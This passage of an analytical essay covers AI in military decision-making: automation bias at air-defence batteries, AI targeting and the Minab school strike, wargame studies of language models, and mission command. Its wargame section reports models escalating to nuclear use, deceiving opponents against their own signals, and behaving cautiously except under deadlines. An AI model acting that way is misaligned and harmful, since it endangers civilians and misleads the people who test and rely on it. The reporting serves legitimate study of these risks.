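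The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified a wider set of causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and Patriot batteries had weak links to other air-defence systems. The board also complained that operation was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties. They fired on friendly aircraft twice, which was about once for every 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of their eleven engagements.

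Other accounts also cite training as a cause. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Hawley's laboratory found that the main human failing was a loss of effective control over decisions to fire.

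The sequence of events is well established, but it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to excessive trust. The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to determine exact causes. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he is a well-informed witness but not a neutral one. A more sceptical crew would still have had a faulty identification system and about a minute to act. Afterwards the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

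### Experiments on reliance and trust

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

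People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from the algorithm. This rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are the most overconfident. But the figures don't show whether people relied on the algorithm too much, because switching is sometimes the right choice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to accept help.

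Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. The estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

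The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but they don't claim to have shown that training made the difference. The cadets were American volunteers at a selective academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, and adjusting for this may not remove all of their advantage. The experiment did not test how people respond when they are tired or under fire.

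The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that the cadets' training did not reduce under-reliance. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But each cadet had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, which comes to about 520 easier rounds with advice, and the study counts 516. So the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the advice agreed, where keeping the first answer isn't a rejection.

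Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. Officers should respond to test results this way if the results are true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy. If the battery's console still shows "tested" after the system has been retrained, the label may mislead well-taught officers most. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

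Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed more senior officers, at the Army and Naval War Colleges, about their trust in AI in October 2023. For *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), one of two papers on the results, each officer read one scenario, in which AI worked at the tactical or strategic level under human or machine oversight. Compared with a scenario that specified neither the level nor the type of oversight, trust was 18.8 per cent lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower for strategic decisions under human oversight. Officers were more willing to support tactical AI under machine oversight than to trust it. The survey used a convenience sample, but the gap between support and trust matters because officers may field a system they privately doubt and then either override it constantly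 or stop paying attention.

In the other part of the study reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), officers rated imaginary systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, and it fell to 0.47 for those that put the most civilians at risk. The article presents these ratings as trust in AI for strategic decisions, although the scenario concerned a new military technology used by Army forces in a large war.

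Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and notes that some scholars call this calibrated trust. That expectation can be wrong, but officers in the two surveys didn't use a working system whose errors they could catch or miss. The surveys therefore show which features reassure officers, but not whether those officers would have stopped the shot at the F-18. Lushenko also notes that the article doesn't explore how trust changes over time.

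### Supervision in Ukraine

Ukraine is the hardest current test of supervision, but most of the public evidence comes from officials, developers and commentators. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, but the piece asks at what point this becomes a formality, with exhausted analysts approving targets they can't properly review.

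That depends on how many analysts there are. At two minutes each, 12,000 checks take 400 hours, or a working week for ten people. At 20 seconds each, two people could do them in the same time. A large army can find ten analysts, so the volume alone doesn't prove that the checks are a formality. Judging that would require knowing how long people look and how often they say no. The piece adds that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza, but Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks there lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

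Losing experienced people may be a bigger threat to supervision. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, with some as low as 30 per cent. When a unit loses operators who have learned where a model fails, it also loses that knowledge, and their replacements have to start from the manual.

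Jamming limits supervision in a simpler way, since nobody can veto an attack over a dead link. In the earlier example, suppose the link works in a share a of the cases when a decision is due, and the weapon attacks anyway when it doesn't. The person still catches four errors in five when the link is up, so

remaining errors = 5% × (1 − 0.8a)

The error rate is 1 per cent with a perfect link, 3 per cent if the link works half the time, and 5 per cent with no link. A weapon that holds fire when it loses contact avoids the added errors but gives the enemy a good reason to jam it. Many Ukrainian drones take a middle course, as in Operation Spiderweb, where a person picks the target and software can steer without the link. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare and that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop.

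Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that during a mass raid, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor fire under rules set beforehand. This is plausible for targets with nobody aboard, but the article gives no count of wrong interceptions to compare with the number of drones stopped.

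Two reports from 2026, both carried second-hand by Homeland Security Newswire, describe attacks made without a communications link. One, from June, claimed that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten "Terminator" drones that lost their link, then used onboard software to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. It is technically believable, but developers stand to gain from such stories, and confirming this one would require video or records from the drones.

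In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The drone carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. This is the stronger report because it rests on hardware that people could examine. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but it doesn't show that the software chose whom to attack, because a person could have loaded a location or a picture of a target before launch. Either way, any human supervision probably ended once the drone took off, and nobody could have called it back when civilians came into view.

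### What might improve supervision

Training on known failures has the best evidence behind it, though most of it is indirect. The Patriot inquiries blamed training that taught crews to trust the software, and the Defense Science Board wanted new training, new displays and more control for operators. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. In the StarCraft experiment, players who studied an AI's past games became better at telling when it would fail. None of this evidence comes from a system that changed weekly, and a drill based on last month's errors can teach crews to doubt the wrong things. The corps could build its drills from the tracks on which the old and new models give different results, which its testers would be reviewing anyway. Showing each crew twenty of these tracks before the new model went live would have taught them about the storks in a few minutes.

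The evidence for showing users the model's uncertainty is mixed. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, showing probabilities had no clear benefit over showing only the answer. The cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" suggests that officers act on information about reliability. A wrong figure is therefore dangerous, and a model's stated confidence is often wrong in new situations. A console could more safely show how often alerts of this type have been right since Monday, along with the number of cases, or "no record yet" if there are none.

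Both aircraft experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. This should help, since a person who has already said "stork" must give up their own judgment to agree with "drone". But neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order mattered. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. This supports answering first, though it isn't a test on soldiers. Answering first also takes time, and some people will cling to a wrong answer. The invented ministry could require people to answer before seeing advice whenever a track might be a piloted aircraft and there are 20 seconds to spare, and drop the rule for small, fast objects close to the depot.

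The case for limiting the number of alerts per operator rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. If a raid puts 60 marks on a console in ten minutes and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, one person can check half of them. A second person with another camera could check the rest. Raising the alert threshold also saves time, but then the crew never sees some of the drones. Too few alerts can also be a problem, because long quiet spells bring back boredom and panic. The corps could mix recorded tracks with known answers into quiet shifts. This would keep crews attentive and measure how many of the model's errors they miss, a figure that armies rarely seem to publish. The software would have to remove these tracks as soon as anything real approached.

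With adjustable autonomy, the system does more by itself in some situations and less in others. A later essay from INSS proposes this for military AI in general, with more human involvement when risks are high, more autonomy when time is short, and compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold. It gives no test results. Hawley complains that the Patriot's automatic mode was almost all or nothing and gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision to fire, so intermediate settings might have helped. But the F-18 was shot down because an officer lost track of which setting his batteries were in, and extra settings would give officers more to keep track of. If the invented battery had several settings, its console should always display, in plain words, what the system will do if nobody intervenes.

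## AI advice in operational and strategic headquarters

Unlike the crew beside the marsh, who could check the console by looking through a camera, staff officers at the corps rarely see what they choose to attack. They work from reports, photographs and databases, and increasingly from decision-support systems, which sort this material or propose targets and plans for a person to decide on. A wrong entry at a headquarters can send several missiles at a building that nobody on the staff has seen, whereas a wrong score at one battery may waste a single missile.

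Much of the AI software in these headquarters does work that junior staff used to do. It fuses reports, for example by working out that a photograph, an intercepted call and a radar track all concern the same vehicle. It also proposes and ranks targets. Newer tools draft alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action, and compare the time, fuel and casualties each is likely to involve. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Palantir's Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven also recommended weapons and used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications.

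AI can greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The comparison doesn't include error rates. If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 did, each handles 100 times as many, and there are 1,980 fewer people who might spot a mistake.

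### One target, from detection to approval

Suppose the invented corps wants to destroy the workshop where the enemy builds its plywood drones, and the corps's software suggests a warehouse as the target. The real procedure varies between armies, but the steps would look something like this.

| Step | What the software does | What a person could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks crates and vans in a drone photograph | The vans belong to a bakery |
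| Fusion | Links the photograph to nearby drone tracks and a four-year-old database entry, "workshop, military" | The age of the entry, if the screen shows it |
| Proposal | Ranks the warehouse third among 60 targets | Nothing in the file explains the high rank |
| Planning | Recommends a missile and a time of day | People queue outside at that time |
| Legal review | Drafts the case for the strike | The draft cites no recent evidence |
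| Approval | Displays a summary to the commander | Nobody can say who last looked at the building |
| Launch | Sends coordinates to the launch crew | Very little, unless the crew has a live picture |

Suppose a target database lists a building as a warehouse, but it is now a bakery. If five people review the target, and each has separate evidence and an even chance of catching the error, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If they all rely on the database entry, and nothing in it looks wrong, they will miss the error every time. A sixth reviewer helps only if that person looks at something else, such as a photograph taken that morning.

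### The opening day in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and says it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer approving 1,000 targets in sequence over those 24 hours, without sleeping, would have had about 86 seconds for each.

Nobody has shown that one officer approved every target within the 24 hours, which would have left 86 seconds for each. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the campaign the result of months and sometimes years of planning against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Defense One (2026) lists headquarters, missile sites and air defences among the first targets, and officers can study most such places long before a war. Several teams can also work at once, and twenty approvers sharing the same 24 hours would have had 29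 minutes per target. The 86 seconds is therefore a lower bound based on an extreme arrangement, and it doesn't measure how long any officer actually spent on a target.

The final checks may still have been rushed. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's investigation, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If ten teams had worked twelve hours a day for three days, they would have had about 22 minutes for each target.

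Later targets may have had less preparation. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) puts the total above 2,000 by 5 March. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is a third of the first day's rate, but fewer of these targets can have come from years of planning. Stanley (2026), a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled the 13,000 strikes and cut targeting times "from days into seconds". It would help to know which steps now take seconds, because finding a file that quickly does no harm, but its contents need a slower check.

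Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign in Iran, said in March in a video reported by DefenseScoop, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Humans may well have made the final decision on every strike in Iran, including the one that hit a school.

### What went wrong at Minab

At least 157 people died at the school in Minab and an adjacent pharmacy, according to Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late September, and Arab News notes that the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. The fullest account comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

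American intelligence had reportedly identified the site as a military compound years earlier, and the error remained despite many chances to correct it. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff later entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took minutes.

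Officers are supposed to catch this kind of error by comparing old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with current imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. It isn't publicly known why this check didn't prevent the strike. Teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check, but none of their members reviewed the site, and the team at Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, had shrunk from ten people to one. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post that nobody cross-checked the target with the Israeli military either (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

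Former military officials, quoted second-hand by Military Times, blamed the school attack on people and the outdated data they had supplied, not on AI. Outdated data also contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Even without AI, a staff using outdated paper lists could have attacked the school in 2026.

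AI could still have contributed in two ways. First, faster list-making left less time for someone to look at a photograph, though no one can show that anyone would have used that time to look. There is better evidence for the second. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that finding such deficiencies isn't its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on the software for a check it wasn't built to perform.

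Targets also go out of date during long preparation, a drawback that Caine's statement does not mention. Suppose 1 per cent of military sites a year change to some other use, and analysts last checked every site on a list of 1,000 five years ago. About 49 of them would no longer be military. Comparing all 1,000 with new images, at 20 minutes each, would take 333 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 28 people, which is a modest effort for an army planning a war.

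Software could narrow the search. The review function that Palantir added to Maven after the strike has already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. The Decoder mentions a proposal to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps. The school had its own website, so such a check might well have identified it.

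Suppose such a check flags 90 per cent of the outdated entries on the list of 1,000 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 92 flags, which analysts could review in 31 hours. Of these, 44 would be right, or almost half, compared with one in six alerts at the battery. But the check would miss five outdated entries, and staff would probably treat them as checked. A check that only reread the old database would miss far more.

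### The Israeli systems reported in Gaza

Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used several machine-learning systems to propose targets, including Habsora ("the Gospel") for buildings and Lavender for people. Arab News relays reports that analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day, and that checks on Lavender's lists were cursory. The Israeli military rejected this description in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify people as terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

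As with Ukraine's Avengers software, outsiders can't settle this from the number of targets alone. They also need to know how many people checked the targets, what other evidence those people had and how often they rejected a name.

### When twenty units use one model

Wrong advice is more dangerous when everyone gets it at the same time. Suppose twenty units each have a 5 per cent chance that their system will fail in the next raid. On average, one system will fail whether the units use separate systems or share one model, but all twenty are much more likely to fail together if they share a model.

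| | Separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no unit fails | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that at least four fail | 1.6% | 5% |
| Chance that all twenty fail | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |

The table assumes that separate systems fail independently and that the shared model fails everywhere or nowhere. Real systems fall somewhere in between. With n units, a failure chance p and a correlation ρ between any two units' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

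√( n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

For the twenty units, this is about 1 when ρ is 0 and 4.4 when ρ is 1. It is already 2.1 when ρ is only 0.2, which could easily happen if different suppliers trained their models on the same combat recordings.

A shared model is the better choice if any single failure would be a disaster, because it gives a 95 per cent chance of no failures. Separate systems are better if the corps can cover three failed units from its reserves but not twenty. A shared model is also easier to repair, since one correction reaches every unit, but an enemy who finds its weakness can use it against every unit.

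A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and NATO has its own version. These users don't all depend on the same model for the same decision, so the table exaggerates their position. But a database shared by several headquarters can also lead them all to make the same mistake. If the corps and an allied headquarters both list the bakery as a workshop, a commander may take this as independent confirmation when both have copied the same entry. The corps could keep a small team that checks the most serious targets without seeing the software's ranking or the original entry. These checks would be slow, so the corps would have to reserve them for targets in towns.

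### Planning with an AI staff

In 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory ran an early test of AI planning. Their system, COA-GPT, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a mission, the terrain and the forces on each side. GPT-4 wrote courses of action in seconds, and a person could comment on a plan and have it rewritten. They tested the plans in a version of StarCraft II with military units. COA-GPT achieved its missions better than earlier AI agents, but lost more of its own troops. The test compared COA-GPT with other software, so it doesn't show whether its plans were as good as a trained staff's.

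Exercises with real officers are messier but more realistic. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two held at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool, which ran GPT-4o.

In one exercise, officers on a course for theatre army staff played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using Donovan at first, because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, which the players realised after half an hour. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They describe the players as anchored, meaning that the first proposal they saw limited what they considered afterwards.

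In the other exercise, Army strategists developed American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they weren't anchored to its level of aggression. But neither they nor Donovan raised Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about things with no precedent, and that no amount of prompting will change this. One exercise can't support so strong a conclusion. The strategists missed Taiwan too, and it isn't an unprecedented topic, since it often comes up in discussions of China. Asking Donovan to list relevant factors missing from the scenario might have been enough to raise it. The conclusion may also not hold for models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

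Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. A better experiment would give some staffs a flawed AI plan and others the same plan from a human planner, then record how many staffs found the flaw and how quickly. If 60 per cent of staffs find it in the human's plan and 30 per cent in the AI's, researchers would need about 42 staffs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few armies could spare 84 staffs, but small groups of students on staff courses could stand in for them.

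### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let language models make the decisions themselves. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. In each game, the same model ran all eight nations. Every day each nation chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion and others with a cyberattack.

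All five models tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mainly from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about how the products that armies buy would behave. In each game, the same model ran every nation, so the results also can't show how a model would respond to an opponent that reasons differently.

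In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models never chose any of the eight options that meant making concessions.

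Payne's most useful result for a headquarters may be that deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 behaved. It was restrained in games without a deadline and tended to lose them. When a game had a fixed end, it escalated sharply and won most of the time. A staff that had tested it only in open-ended exercises would have judged it cautious and then relied on it in a crisis with an ultimatum.

The 95 per cent figure is much less informative because it represents 20 games out of 21. Even if the games were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent. In Payne's scenarios, the models also had nuclear weapons available and were asked to win. No people played the same games, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

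Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of older AI models with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed in many specific actions. Telling a model that the players it simulated were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

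None of these experiments had a model advise a human leader who was free to ignore it, which is how a headquarters would probably use one. The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon would not cover such advice, because a human would still make the decision. A useful experiment would give human players advice from a model that favours force, advice from one that favours restraint, or no advice, and measure how much their decisions changed.

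### Johnson's case against tactical limits

Some governments might respond to results like these by keeping AI out of strategic decisions and using it only for tactical ones. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues that this would do little to contain its strategic effects. His article *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022) uses a model of decision-making by the American air force officer John Boyd, in which people observe, orient, decide and act. To orient is to make sense of what one has observed, using experience, culture and purpose. In outline, the argument is:

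1. Strategic decisions depend on orientation in new and ambiguous situations.
2. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, so it can't reliably do this part of the work.
3. Armed forces are coming to depend on AI at all levels, and what happens at the tactical level has strategic consequences.
4. So confining AI to tactical tasks won't confine its effects, and human judgment becomes more important as AI spreads.

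A 1983 incident supports the first premise. A Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, and he refused to report the warning as a confirmed attack. His reasoning depended on knowing what a first strike is for, which he could not have learned from the sensor data. But human orientation also fails, as it did when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification.

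The second premise has held up less well. Payne reports that his models reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes deceived them, in crises that no one had written about before. The qualifier "reliably" is still partly justified, because the same model behaved so differently when it faced a deadline.

The third premise is the strongest, and the invented batteries show how such effects could spread. At the error rate assumed earlier, each battery wrongly marks a piloted aircraft as hostile about once a year, so all twenty together make about 20 such errors a year. If crews fire on one in ten of these aircraft, they will fire on about two a year, and one could be a neutral country's airliner. Errors can also distort the reports sent up the chain of command. When the bad release mistook storks for threats, it more than doubled the alerts beside the marsh. A minister who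 saw only the totals could have concluded that the enemy was stepping up its attacks, and might have ordered retaliation.

The conclusion goes further than these premises allow. Keeping AI out of the minister's office wouldn't prevent either accident, but it would remove the danger of a model advising the minister to retaliate. Limits on tactical systems can also reduce their strategic effects. For example, requiring a person to examine every track that might be a piloted aircraft would put fewer airliners at risk, whatever the level of command. The rule Johnson criticises would work better if it restricted AI according to how much damage an error could do, rather than by level of command.

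### Which decisions suit AI advice

CSET and the American research institute RAND have both proposed criteria for using AI in command. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) tells commanders to consider the system's scope, meaning the tasks and conditions it was built for, the quality of its data, and how people will interact with it. In RAND's more detailed *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021), Matthew Walsh and colleagues list ten features of a command problem, such as how quickly conditions change, how complete the information is, how clear the goals are and how serious a mistake would be. They compare these with what an AI system can offer, such as robustness or explanations. They found that command problems differ greatly from the games in which AI had its famous successes.

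Both sets of criteria lead to similar answers for common tasks.

| Task | Is the goal clear? | Are there good data? | Can the staff check the advice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing supply convoys | Yes | Usually | Yes, on a map |
| Choosing a missile for a known bunker | Yes | Yes, from weapons tests | Yes |
| Confirming that a site is still military | Yes | Only if someone keeps them up to date | Yes, with new images |
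| Judging whether an enemy threat is a bluff | Partly | Very few | Rarely before the decision |

The criteria are sensible, and staff could apply them today to most tasks in the table, but the answers depend on what officers already believe. According to The New Indian Express, people at every stage were highly confident that the Minab site was military. They would presumably have said yes if asked whether the data were good. Someone who was mistaken would have found it harder to meet a requirement to state the date of the last image and what a named person saw in it.

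A procurement office can work through RAND's ten features when it chooses a system, while CSET's questions are short enough for a colonel to answer before an operation. Neither set gives a threshold, so two colonels could give the same answers and still decide differently. Like test results, the answers also go out of date when engineers retrain the system or the enemy changes its drones.

AI advice is most valuable when a staff has too little time to do the work itself, but then it also has too little time to check the advice. This hardly matters for a convoy, because a wrong turn delays it by an hour. For a strike in a town, the staff could check known targets in advance and treat a lack of time to check the others as a reason to postpone them.

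### Does reliance erode judgment?

Wilcox and Metcalf claim that officers who become comfortable with AI, or dependent on it, will gradually lose their ability to think critically and creatively. Their exercises don't test this claim. A player who defers to a machine for an afternoon shows automation bias, but might still plan well without the machine the next day. To detect a gradual loss of ability, researchers would have to follow people for months or years and test how well they think without AI.

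The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also more like the crew's job than a general's.

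Relying on AI could plausibly weaken officers' planning skills, because planning takes practice. For example, an officer who would otherwise draft 100 plans in a two-year post would draft only 10 if software wrote the other 90. The lost practice matters most for captains and majors, who learn to judge plans partly by writing bad ones. Today's generals learned before the software arrived, so an army might not notice any loss of skill until today's captains become generals.

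AI could also strengthen officers' judgment. Staff officers spend much of their time formatting slides and retyping unit positions, which doesn't make them better commanders. An officer who uses the saved hours to compare six plans instead of two could gain judgment. Whether AI strengthens or weakens judgment overall probably depends on whether officers think about the problem before seeing an answer. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs think first, and that training show officers how the models fail before anyone uses them in operations.

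An army could measure the erosion of its staffs' planning skills fairly cheaply. Twice a year, each staff would plan an operation without AI, and outside officers would grade the plans without knowing who wrote them or how much the staff normally used the software. If heavy users' grades fell over several years and light users' grades didn't, the army would have good evidence of erosion. The tests would also let staffs practice for when jamming cuts their headquarters off from its software.

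## Delegation and responsibility along the chain of command

However well a staff plans, it has to leave most decisions in a battle to subordinates. Armies delegate these decisions under a doctrine called mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues want to extend to autonomous systems. The idea is attractive because commanders have always relied on people whose minds they can't read. But human subordinates are responsible for what they do, and it is less clear who is responsible when part of a decision came from a model.

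### What mission command requires

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that no plan was certain beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He therefore gave only the most essential orders and left tactical details to the officers on the spot. American forces train for mission command partly so that units can carry on if they lose contact with their superiors.

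The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), the manual on mission command, lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, a clear commander's intent, orders that specify the goal but not the method, disciplined initiative, and acceptance of risk. Fazekas (2023), in *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a shorter list but considers every item essential.

According to the manual, a commander has to build and maintain several of these conditions. Commanders judge competence through training, keep reassessing it, and decide how much to delegate partly on that basis. Shared understanding comes from common schooling and doctrine, and it can fade. Trust grows out of shared experience, and there are few ways to build it faster. The commander's intent should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

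One of the manual's examples is an April 1864 letter from Ulysses S. Grant to William T. Sherman. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and get as far as he could into enemy country. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent it six days later and promised not to let side issues distract him. This let Grant check that Sherman had understood him before anyone marched.

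According to the manual, how tightly a commander should control a subordinate depends on factors such as risk, training, trust and legal or ethical ambiguity. Commanders also keep some decisions for themselves. Although they can delegate authority, "they cannot delegate responsibility".

### Can a learning system be a subordinate?

The argument for commanding a learning system in this way runs roughly as follows:

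1. A commander may delegate a task to anyone who is competent, understands the intent and has earned trust, without knowing how they reason.
2. Tests can show that a learning system is competent.
3. The system can act on the commander's intent.
4. It can earn trust through a good record.
5. The commander remains responsible for what it does, as with a human subordinate.
6. So the commander may delegate tasks to it as to a human subordinate.

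Premise 1 is true of people partly because they share a great deal of understanding that nobody includes in orders. A captain told to guard a depot knows that this doesn't include shooting down an ambulance helicopter. Engineers can write such rules as limits outside the model, but only the rules they think of.

Tests show a model's competence for the version and conditions tested. A lieutenant who has never seen a plywood drone usually knows this and can say so, but the battery's early model classified an unfamiliar light aircraft as hostile with almost complete certainty.

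The premise about intent is weakest for the battery's model, which only scores tracks. Planning software based on a language model can do more with a written statement of intent. At present someone usually has to program the intent by hand, which takes time, so Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool could interpret a statement that a commander had written freely. *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (Payne, 2015) raises a problem that better language skills won't remove. Commanders often discover how much they are willing to lose, or how hard they want to fight, only as events unfold, so they can't include this in an order beforehand.

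Supporters could reply that Grant had the same problem, and that a commander can ask software for a plan just as Grant asked Sherman. Asking for a plan helps, but a language model can write a convincing one and later act differently. Comparing the system's choices with the commander's in 50 situations would be more informative. If they agreed on 48, the true rate of disagreement could still be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, and the commander would want to know whether the two disagreements involved civilians.

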